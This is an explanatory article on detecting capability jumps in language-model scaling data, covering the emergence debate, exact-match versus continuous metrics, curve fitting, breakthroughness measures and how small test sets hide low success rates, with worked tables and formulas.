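# Detecting capability jumps in AI scaling data: metrics, curve fits and the limits of correlation

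## What counts as a jump in scaling data

Scaling data record how AI models score on tests as developers make the models larger or train them with more compute. Each data point pairs a score with a measure of scale, usually the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP). Researchers draw a line or curve through the points and extend it to guess how a bigger model will score.

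BIG-bench is a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled to test language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, scores on most of the tasks rose smoothly with model size, but scores on some stayed near zero and then jumped. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps reflect changes in the models or the way people measure them, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested. The question is hard to settle partly because "jump" has several meanings, each of which requires different data.

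### Where the points come from

The cleanest scaling data come from one model family at several sizes. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives results for eight sizes of the model, the largest with 175 billion parameters. Within a family, the design and training text stay roughly the same, so differences in score mostly reflect differences in size. That assumption needs checking in newer families. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that use all their parameters on every input. The team trained the smaller ones partly by distillation, which uses the outputs of larger models, so their scores partly reflect the larger models' ability. Some families also provide few sizes to compare. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that tests of Google's PaLM often include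 just three (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters).

Another option is to pool many public models and plot their scores against training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Pooling gives far more data points, but it mixes the effect of scale with the effects of everything else that changed between models. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, though estimates from different model families range from no fall to fiftyfold. A recent model can therefore score well above the line for older models even if scale had no unusual effect.

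The remaining kind of data tracks the best models by release date instead of size. It is the right data for testing whether AI progress has sped up, but it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of extra compute, because budgets grow over time while methods and training data also improve.

### Benchmarks, metrics and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score: exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right, while a continuous metric gives partial credit. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, builds both into the definition of an ability:

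$$A_s = \mathbb{E}\,[\,m(M_s, x, y)\,]$$

Here $M_s$ is the model at scale $s$, $x$ is a question with correct answer $y$, and $m$ is the metric. The ability $A_s$ is the average score over the chosen questions. Changing the questions or the metric changes what $A_s$ measures, and may change the shape of its curve across scales.

Every benchmark also has a floor, the score of a model with no ability at the task. The floor is about zero on open-ended questions and 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, because a model can guess at random. Models at the floor can still differ greatly in capability. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

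Loss does not have this floor problem. A language model reads text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text.

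Training also involves chance. Two runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting state, can end with different scores. Most large models are trained only once, so some of the gap in scores between two neighbouring model sizes may be due to chance.

The logistic curve is the S-shape that scores tend to follow between floor and ceiling. Ho and colleagues write a model's score on a benchmark as

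$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(c-d)}}$$

where $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how steep the middle of the curve is. When capability equals difficulty the score is 50%. With $a = 1$, a model four units short of the difficulty scores about 2%, and each further unit of capability takes it to 5%, 12%, 27% and then 50%. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues adopt as a simplification and do not claim to be true.

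### Logarithmic and linear axes

Nearly all scaling plots put size or compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is as wide as the step from 10 to 100 billion. One reason is room, since the models on a single plot can differ in compute by a factor of thousands or more. The better reason is that compute seems to act by multiplication. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, start from the standard finding that loss falls as a power law,

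$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants, and $L$ is the part of the loss that training can remove. Multiplying compute by a fixed factor then cuts $L$ by a fixed fraction, however much compute the developer started with. For a model that is already nearly right, they calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. Benchmark scores, for their part, tend to follow an S-shape in the logarithm of compute.

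Scores from five of the GPT-3 models show the effect of the choice of axis. The scores below are for TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. The gains in the last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Parameters (billions) | Score (%) | Points gained per extra billion | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 19.7 | | |
| 2.7 | 31.3 | 8.3 | 37 |
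| 6.7 | 38.7 | 1.9 | 19 |
| 13 | 41.8 | 0.49 | 11 |
| 175 | 64.3 | 0.14 | 20 |

On a linear axis, the four smaller models fall within about the first 7% of the width and the largest is at the far edge, so the scores appear to rise steeply and then go almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, the same four models spread over nearly half the plot, and all five points lie close to a straight line. A straight line fitted to the four smaller models on the logarithmic axis predicts 68% for the largest, close to the actual 64.3%. A straight line fitted to them on the linear axis predicts 307%, an impossible score.

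A logarithmic axis for model size can also mislead. If every extra billion parameters added exactly half a point to a test score, starting from zero, the five models would score 0.65, 1.35, 3.35, 6.5 and 87.5%. These scores form a straight line on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one they look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden leap. Whether scores jumped therefore always depends on the axis, and "jumped on a log scale" means that the last multiplication of size raised the score far more than the earlier ones did.

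### The correlation coefficient

Researchers often sum up how well a straight line describes such points with the correlation coefficient, $r$. For points with horizontal positions $x_i$ and scores $y_i$, whose averages are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \;\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

To calculate the correlation, we multiply each point's signed distance from the average position by its signed distance from the average score, then add up the products. We then divide the sum by a term that measures how spread out the positions and scores are, which keeps the result between -1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relation.

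$R^2$ compares the errors that remain after fitting a line with the variation that was there to begin with:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the score that the line gives for point $i$. It is the share of the variance in the scores that the line explains, and for an ordinary least-squares line it equals $r$ squared. The five TriviaQA scores give $r = 0.99$ and $R^2 = 0.98$ on the logarithmic axis, against 0.88 and 0.78 on the linear one. A high $r$ does not rule out a jump, though.

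### Three meanings of "jump"

A jump can mean a score far above a line fitted to smaller models. By this test, the largest GPT-3 model did not jump on TriviaQA. It gained 22.5 points over the next size down, the biggest gain in the table, but still scored slightly below the trend. For three-digit addition, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. A line through the two smaller models, with model size on a logarithmic axis, predicts about 32% for the largest, so its actual score is about 48 points above the line. This comparison is a weak test because two points always fit a line perfectly and can't show how much scatter is normal. A good test needs a single model family, trained alike, with several smaller sizes and ideally more than one seed at each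 size.

People also use "jump" for a curve that is flat and then steep. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe this pattern, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. To see it, a researcher needs several model sizes on the flat part and several above it, and enough test questions to tell a true zero from a small success rate. With only three sizes, the bend could be almost anywhere. Even with more, its position depends on how one defines it. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where scores first rise above the floor. Krakauer and colleagues call the 8% score at that size a slight improvement and place the sudden rise at 175 billion.

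A score that stays flat and then rises steeply is not necessarily a surprise. In the logistic example above, capability rose in equal steps and the score went 2, 5, 12, 27, 50. A straight line fitted to the first three scores predicts 21% for the last, 29 points too low, but the right logistic curve predicts exactly 50%. Finding that curve from the flat part alone is harder, and may not be possible. Krakauer and colleagues also object to how the word "emergence" is used. In complexity science, it means that a system has come to allow a new and simpler description, and this need not happen abruptly.

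The last meaning is an acceleration, a lasting change of slope over time. Detecting one requires plotting the best models by release date on a scale that is not capped at 100%. Ho and colleagues built such a scale by fitting many benchmarks together. They then fitted two straight segments to the capability scores and let the fit choose the date of the breakpoint between them, which fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the breakpoint and 0.689 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.95, just under the ratio of 2 they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. A single outstanding model cannot establish an acceleration, because if its successors improve at the old rate, the level has risen once but the slope has not changed. It takes a run of later releases to tell the two cases apart.

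### The dispute and its stakes

Wei and colleagues argue that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so extending the trend from smaller models fails to predict them. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that models improve gradually and the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric or from too few test questions. A third position is that earlier gains on a task are a poor guide to later gains, whatever the curve's shape.

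These explanations have different implications for forecasting. If metrics create the jumps, the remedy is to extrapolate a continuous metric instead. If the jumps are real, a smooth curve through the smaller models is a poor reason to expect smooth progress in larger ones. And if past gains on a task carry little information about future ones, forecasting task by task will work poorly even with a better metric. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, raised the practical concern with Quanta Magazine: "How do we not get surprised by the next generation of models?"

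People who set safety thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra safeguards must begin, need to know that a model is approaching a threshold before it crosses. Gradual improvement gives them that warning. If capability jumps, one model can test safely below the threshold and the next size up can land far above it, so the threshold has to be lower or the tests more frequent. Fogelson and colleagues show that two closely related measures of the same capability can also support opposite policies, depending on whether the measure has an upper limit. And if a developer defines the threshold as a pass rate on whole tasks, the score may stay at its minimum until shortly before the model crosses the threshold, even if partial-credit scores on the same tasks had been rising for several model sizes.

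## The case that jumps are real and missed by trends from smaller models

The evidence for this position comes mainly from 2022. That year Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that only larger models showed, Google's PaLM team compared its largest model with a forecast from two smaller ones, and the BIG-bench team devised a measure of how suddenly a score rises. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. They remain the standard evidence on how abilities grew between about 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training compute.

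People who hold this position accept that loss falls smoothly as models grow, but argue that particular abilities can still jump. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) compares this to weather, because a seasonal average is easier to forecast than the weather on any one day, since single data points vary more than broad averages. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds that developers train a model only to predict the next word and can't test it on every possible task, so nobody has a full list of what it can do. For example, according to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), people didn't discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step in writing until several months after its wide release.

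### How common the pattern was

Wei and colleagues looked for tasks on which models score about as well as random guessing up to some scale and substantially better above it. They took their examples from published results for several model families, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Because they selected tasks that fit this pattern, their examples show that it exists but not how often it occurs.

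To find out how often, they sorted every BIG-bench task by the shape of its curve (they count 210 tasks, slightly more than the usual 204). Two of the authors did this by hand. They set no numerical cut-off for "near-random", on the grounds that any cut-off would be just as subjective, and they published their labels. Adding up their lists gives these totals:

| Pattern | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
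| Score rises smoothly with size | 58 | 28% |
| Near random, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| No model does better than random | 45 | 21% |
| Other (too noisy, unrelated to size, incomplete) | 40 | 19% |

Jumps were therefore not a rare curiosity. They slightly outnumbered smooth rises.

Some of the 67 may not be effects of scale, though. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists the model in which each ability first appeared. Three first appeared in the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the smallest of its family, so PaLM's own curve has no flat part on those tasks. Another 14 first appeared in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which used less training compute than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models, which had failed at them. PaLM's scores on those 14 tasks may well have jumped between 8 and 62 billion parameters, but something besides scale determined where the jump came. Wei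 and colleagues suggest better training data, with more code and more languages, and differences in design. Excluding all 17 leaves 50 tasks, or 24% of BIG-bench.

### Where scores left the floor

One BIG-bench task mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 and LaMDA both scored close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3's score then rose at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (13 billion parameters) and LaMDA's at about 10<sup>23</sup> (68 billion). Two separately trained families show the same pattern, so a fluke in one training run is unlikely to explain it. But the rises occurred at compute levels about fivefold apart, so no single compute threshold applies to every model. Wei and colleagues make the same point, and expect better data and methods to bring abilities to smaller models.

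Gopher's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, look even more dramatic. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* reports that every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and that the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The second-largest model had 7.1 billion parameters and used about 1/43 as much compute as the largest. Because the gap between them is so wide, the score could have risen steadily over most of it or sharply within a small part of it.

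It is also unclear what Gopher had learned. Wei and colleagues suggest that answering knowledge questions across many subjects might require a model above a certain scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute jumps on MMLU to the model learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which it must do before its knowledge can show. Of the 137 abilities in Wei's list, 51 are MMLU subjects. If the format is the obstacle, many of those 51 entries record the same jump.

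The best example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Then the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which was trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute and still read text in one direction, scored above chance. Anyone extrapolating from the GPT-3 results would have predicted no progress, and the redesign that experts had proposed turned out to be unnecessary.

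Some training and prompting methods follow the same pattern. Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but made a 68-billion-parameter model better at them. A researcher who tried it only on the smaller models would have concluded that it hurts performance. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, so this threshold too depended on the method.

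### PaLM and the line through two points

Labelling curves by hand leaves room for judgement. Chowdhery and colleagues (2022), in *PaLM: Scaling Language Modeling with Pathways*, used a numerical test instead. For each BIG-bench task, they drew a straight line through PaLM's scores at 8 and 62 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic axis, and extended it to the 540-billion-parameter model. Writing $y_8$, $y_{62}$ and $y_{540}$ for the three scores, the projection is

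$$\hat{y}_{540} = y_{62} + \frac{\log(540/62)}{\log(62/8)}\,(y_{62} - y_8) \approx y_{62} + 1.06\,(y_{62} - y_8)$$

The two steps in size are almost equal on a logarithmic axis, so the line predicts that the second step will bring about the same gain as the first. The discontinuity is the actual score minus the projected one:

$$D = y_{540} - \hat{y}_{540}$$

If the score on a task went from 20% to 25% and then to 60%, the projection would be about 30% and the discontinuity about 30 points. Chowdhery and colleagues found discontinuities of more than 10 points on 25% of the tasks and more than 20 points on 15%.

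A forecaster watching only PaLM's average score on BIG-bench would have had no warning of its jumps on individual tasks. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, report that the average over 58 tasks followed a log-linear trend. But *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) assembled 21 BIG-bench tasks, mostly ones on which PaLM stayed fairly flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and then improved suddenly at 540 billion. The largest model scored 97.7% on one of the commonsense tasks and 92.3% on another.

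How much can a line through two points bear? Besides leaving no scatter by which to judge a surplus, it magnifies errors in the scores. Rearranging the formula gives

$$D \approx y_{540} - 2.06\,y_{62} + 1.06\,y_8$$

If each score has an independent standard error of $\sigma$, the standard error of $D$ is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1 + 2.06^2 + 1.06^2} \approx 2.5\,\sigma$$

On a task with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which gives the discontinuity a standard error of about 12.6 points. Even if the true trend were straight, about 21% of such tasks would beat the line by more than 10 points by chance, and about 6% would beat it by more than 20. With 1,000 questions per task, the standard error of the discontinuity falls to about 4 points, and fewer than 1% of tasks would beat the line by more than 10 points by chance.

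BIG-bench tasks vary in size, and the logical arguments task, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has only 32 questions. The calculation probably overstates the noise, because all three models answer the same questions and so part of the error cancels. Even so, it is a reason to give more weight to the 15% of tasks above the higher cut-off than to the 25% above the lower one. Counting the tasks that fall equally far below the line would be a useful check, since luck alone would produce about as many below as above.

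A smooth curve can also produce a large discontinuity on this test. On a logistic curve like the one in the earlier example, the two smaller models score 2% and 12%, and the largest scores about 50%. The straight line reaches only 23%, so the test would measure a discontinuity of 27 points.

The jump is still not easy to forecast, because the prediction is sensitive to small changes in the smallest model's score. If chance had moved that score to 1%, the same method would predict 68% for the largest model, and at 3% it would predict 40%. The PaLM test is therefore good evidence that straight-line projections from the smaller models failed on many tasks. Showing that no better curve could have worked would take more model sizes and more accurate scores near the floor.

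### Linearity and breakthroughness

Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Imitation Game*, the paper that introduced BIG-bench, took an approach that uses every available model size. They gave each task one number for how steadily its score rises and another for how suddenly. Take scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$ in order of model size, and let $z_i = y_{i+1} - y_i$ be the change from one size to the next, with $n$ changes in all. As *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) restates them, linearity $L$ and breakthroughness $B$ are

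$$L = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i^2}} \qquad\qquad B = \frac{I(y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(z_i^2)}}$$

The numerator $I(y)$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Both formulas divide this improvement by a typical step. Linearity uses the root mean square, which gives a big step a lot of weight, while breakthroughness uses the median, which may not change at all because of one.

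In the steady series 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, the overall improvement is 40 and every step is 10, so both measures equal 40 / 10 = 4.

In the series 10, 11, 12, 13, 50, the improvement is still 40, but the steps are 1, 1, 1 and 37. Their squares are 1, 1, 1 and 1,369, with a mean of 343 and a root mean square of 18.5, so linearity falls to 2.2. The median of the squares is the average of the middle two, which is 1 regardless of the size of the large step, so breakthroughness rises to 40.

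| Scores at five sizes | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 50 | 2.2 | 40 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 50 | 2.0 | 400 |
| 10, 12, 9, 11, 50 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2, 30, 50 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

In the third row, the small steps shrink from 1 point to 0.1. The jump is almost the same size as before, but breakthroughness increases tenfold. If the first four scores were identical, the formula would divide by zero. In the fourth row, a few points of scatter among the low scores bring breakthroughness down to 16. A very high value therefore means that the score barely changed between most model sizes. If two jumps have values of 40 and 400, there is almost no way to tell from those values which jump was bigger.

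Breakthroughness misses the change in the last row, where the score stays flat for two steps and then climbs for two. Half the steps are large, which makes the median large too, so breakthroughness falls below its value for the steady series. The measure detects a jump only when more than half the steps are tiny, which depends partly on which model sizes the developer happened to train.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* used both measures to choose 12 steadily improving tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks, but also relied on checking the curves by eye because the measures alone were insufficient. Zhao and Qin's team trained small models on a counting task from hundreds of different seeds. With the same data and settings, some seeds produced a smooth rise in performance across model sizes and others a sudden one, so a task's breakthroughness can vary from one training run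 to the next.

*Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by a BIG-bench contributor, reports that tasks relying heavily on knowledge or memorisation improved gradually, while breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components and on tasks with brittle metrics, where a small change in the output can make a right answer wrong.

Wei and colleagues' hand labels only partly match this pattern. The categories with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, and scores on many multi-step tasks were still flat for every model. They concluded that task type showed no clear trend. The two findings may differ partly because breakthroughness ranks curves by shape, whereas Wei and colleagues asked whether a score had risen above chance.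 Either way, the type of task is a weak basis for predicting which ability will jump next.

### Why a threshold might exist inside the model

Wei and colleagues suggest a reason abilities might appear suddenly, which would strengthen the case that jumps are real. A transformer, the design behind these language models, processes its input through a stack of layers, and a problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers. If so, a model with too few layers couldn't solve the problem however long it trained.

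*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task with different levels of difficulty, each of which requires a transformer to have a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the view that emergence is a mirage, because a more lenient metric doesn't enable a model with too few layers to solve the task.

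The result shows that thresholds can be real properties of models, but it is harder to connect to the 2022 benchmarks. Nobody designed those tasks to need a known number of layers, and the larger models also had more parameters per layer and more training compute. Size is also only part of the explanation, since PaLM succeeded with 62 billion parameters where GPT-3 had failed with 175 billion.

### Whether the whole answer is right

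Critics object that many jumps come from metrics that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Wei replies that for many tasks people want a fully correct answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary. On this view, exact match, rather than partial credit, measures the ability itself.

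The argument is stronger for long tasks. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete trains, the height of the jump rises gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning often works this way because one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. If a task has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about three times in five.

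The same goes for misuse. An attacker who asks a model for code to break into a computer needs code that works, and a program with one fatal mistake may be useless. If a larger model writes working programs where a smaller one wrote programs that almost worked, the danger has jumped, even if the quality of the code improved only slightly and at a steady rate.

By this argument, a jump can matter even if the separate steps improve steadily. But that steady improvement might have given warning, so the argument doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable. Wei accepts this. He writes that a smoother measure would be very significant if it could predict the score people care about, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one doing so for exact match or multiple choice. He and his co-authors had already looked at loss on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. Loss improved among small models whose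 scores were still near random, but the researchers couldn't use it to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

Wei also responds to critics who say that the curve would look smooth if enough model sizes were tested. He grants that it might, since adding one parameter to a model with a million won't turn it from a failing model into a good one. But forecasters would still see a flat stretch with no sign of the later rise. He notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, while some other behaviours were unpredictable even from models trained with half the compute.

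## The case that metrics and small test sets create the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score answers. On their account, the rate at which models get individual tokens right improves smoothly with size, but a metric that gives no partial credit turns this into a flat line followed by a steep rise. Small test sets make the flat part look flatter than it is, because they often fail to detect low success rates. When a model family has few large models, the rise can also fall between two of them and look sudden.

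Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that scoring long answers by exact match may make gradual gains look like emergence, though they called this an incomplete explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues later added a formula to predict how a metric would distort a score, and three sets of tests. They also used a stricter definition, calling an ability emergent only if the change is both sharp and unpredictable, but most of their evidence concerns sharpness.

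### From single tokens to whole answers

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, and that the tokens are independent, which means that an error in one place makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting two tokens right is then $p \times p$, and for an answer of $L$ tokens

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^L$$

Each token is wrong with probability $1-p$. Adding this up over the whole answer gives

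$$\text{expected wrong tokens} = L(1-p)$$

The count of wrong tokens falls in a straight line as $p$ rises, but exact match follows a curve that stays near zero for a long time. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

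Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right to score on exact match, and its errors are independent. Raising its per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes an average of two wrong tokens per answer but adds less than 3 points to the exact-match score. The score rises by 25 points when per-token accuracy goes from 0.9 to 0.95, although that removes an average of just half a wrong token per answer.

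To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, $N$. Loss is the negative logarithm of $p$, so

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{exact match}) = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants and $\alpha$ is negative. On a logarithmic size axis, a larger $L$ moves the exact-match curve to the right without making it any steeper. Long answers look more sudden because, over the sizes that a developer happened to train, more of the flat part is visible. The steepness depends on $\alpha$ alone. At its steepest, the curve climbs at a rate of about $85\,|\alpha|$ points per tenfold increase in size.

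The GPT-3 scores for three-digit addition (1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters) fit this formula well. Fitting it to the two smaller models gives an $\alpha$ of about −0.78 and a prediction of 72% for the largest, compared with 32% from the straight line. But this is one task, picked in hindsight, and the prediction is sensitive to rounding. If the smallest model's true score were 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction would be 81% or 63%.

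The same example shows that the metric doesn't explain the whole jump. If loss on addition had fallen only at the general rate that Fogelson and colleagues calculated, halving with each 90-fold increase in compute, exact match would have risen from 8% to about 18%. Reaching 80% required the loss on these sums to fall about elevenfold between the two largest models. That fall may well have been smooth, but the choice of metric doesn't explain why it was so much faster than the general trend.

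### When errors are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, and in an appendix that a model's error rate varies from token to token. The formula $p^L$ depends on independence, but the expected number of wrong tokens does not, because expected values add even when errors are linked.

A model that gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers averages one wrong token per answer, but its exact-match score depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are independent, 35% of its answers are wholly right. If they bunch together, so that one answer in ten is wrong in every token and the others are perfect, 90% are wholly right. If every answer contains exactly one wrong token, none are. A model could therefore go from 35% to 90% on exact match with no change in its accuracy per token, just because its errors began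 to bunch, and a metric that counts wrong tokens would not show the jump.

The formula also fails when difficulty is uneven. If nine tokens are easy (99% right) and one is hard (9% right), the average is still 90%, but only 8% of answers are wholly right. Differences between questions have the opposite effect: if a model answers half the questions perfectly and gets 80% of tokens right on the rest, 55% of its answers are wholly right. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds a related effect when models make repeated attempts at a problem. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because a few very hard problems come to account for most of the remaining failures. Using one value of $p$ for a whole benchmark can therefore give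 the wrong shape of curve.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the independent-error formula on newer models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 eight repetitive tasks, including multiplication and list reversal, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted poorly, and their analysis suggests that errors at different points in an answer are correlated. In their own model, small errors build up inside the network and produce a wrong token only when they cross a threshold. Its simplest case gives an accuracy of

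$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r\,\ell^2)}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the task and $r$ is a noise rate. (The general formula has one more parameter, for the number of plausible ways to go wrong.) With $r = 0.001$, accuracy is almost 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. Independent errors that also gave 67% at length 30 would give 88% at length 10 and 26% at length 100. The real models thus stayed accurate for longer and then failed faster. The new formula fitted most of the data well but failed completely on plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because that model switches methods as the numbers get longer.

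*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attributes most failures to a small share of key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10% of the text, and treats the rest as nearly safe. If so, the exponent should be the number of key tokens, which can be much smaller than $L$. The article reviews other people's findings and doesn't fit the model to a benchmark, so it is weaker evidence. Still, $p^L$ is best used to show how a metric can bend a curve, because it is too crude to calculate a particular score from an average error rate.

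### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Compounding errors can't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Schaeffer and colleagues explain these by a threshold. The usual metric gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and nothing otherwise, so on a question with two options, a rise from 49% to 51% takes the score from 0 to 1. Zhao writes the same idea as

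$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

where $Z_s$ is a hidden continuous score for a model at scale $s$ and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The threshold makes the benchmark score rise sharply when the questions are about equally hard for the model, but has only a mild effect when their difficulty varies widely. Suppose the average probability of the correct option rises from 50% to 54%, and the probabilities on individual questions follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the share of questions above the 50% threshold rises from 50% to 98%. If it is 20 points, the share rises only to 58%.

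It also doesn't produce a long flat stretch at the guessing rate by itself. In the example, the score starts to rise as soon as the average probability does. A benchmark score stays at the guessing rate over several model sizes only if the probabilities barely move, or if the gains come on questions where the model still gives a wrong option a higher probability.

The Brier score is a continuous alternative. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gives to the correct outcome, so lower is better. A small improvement in that probability, from 49% to 51%, lowers the score only slightly, from 0.260 to 0.240.

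### What a score of zero can hide

The lowest success rate above zero that a 100-question test can record is 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test. A model whose true success rate is 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong, and in that case it looks the same on a plot as a model with no ability.

A rule from medical statistics says how much a zero can hide. If the true success rate is $s$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $s$ gives

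$$s \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For AI tests, the rule gives the highest success rate reasonably compatible with a score of zero. The last column below converts that rate into per-token accuracy on ten-token answers, assuming independent errors.

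| Questions, all answered wrongly | Highest compatible success rate | Matching accuracy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 44% |

A model can therefore fail all 100 questions on a test while getting about 70% of the tokens right. Longer answers make the problem much worse. At 50% accuracy per token, a model gets a ten-token answer entirely right about once in 1,000 attempts and a twenty-token answer about once in a million. Counting wrong tokens requires far less data. A set of 100 ten-token answers contains 1,000 tokens, enough to estimate an accuracy of 50% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points if the errors are independent.

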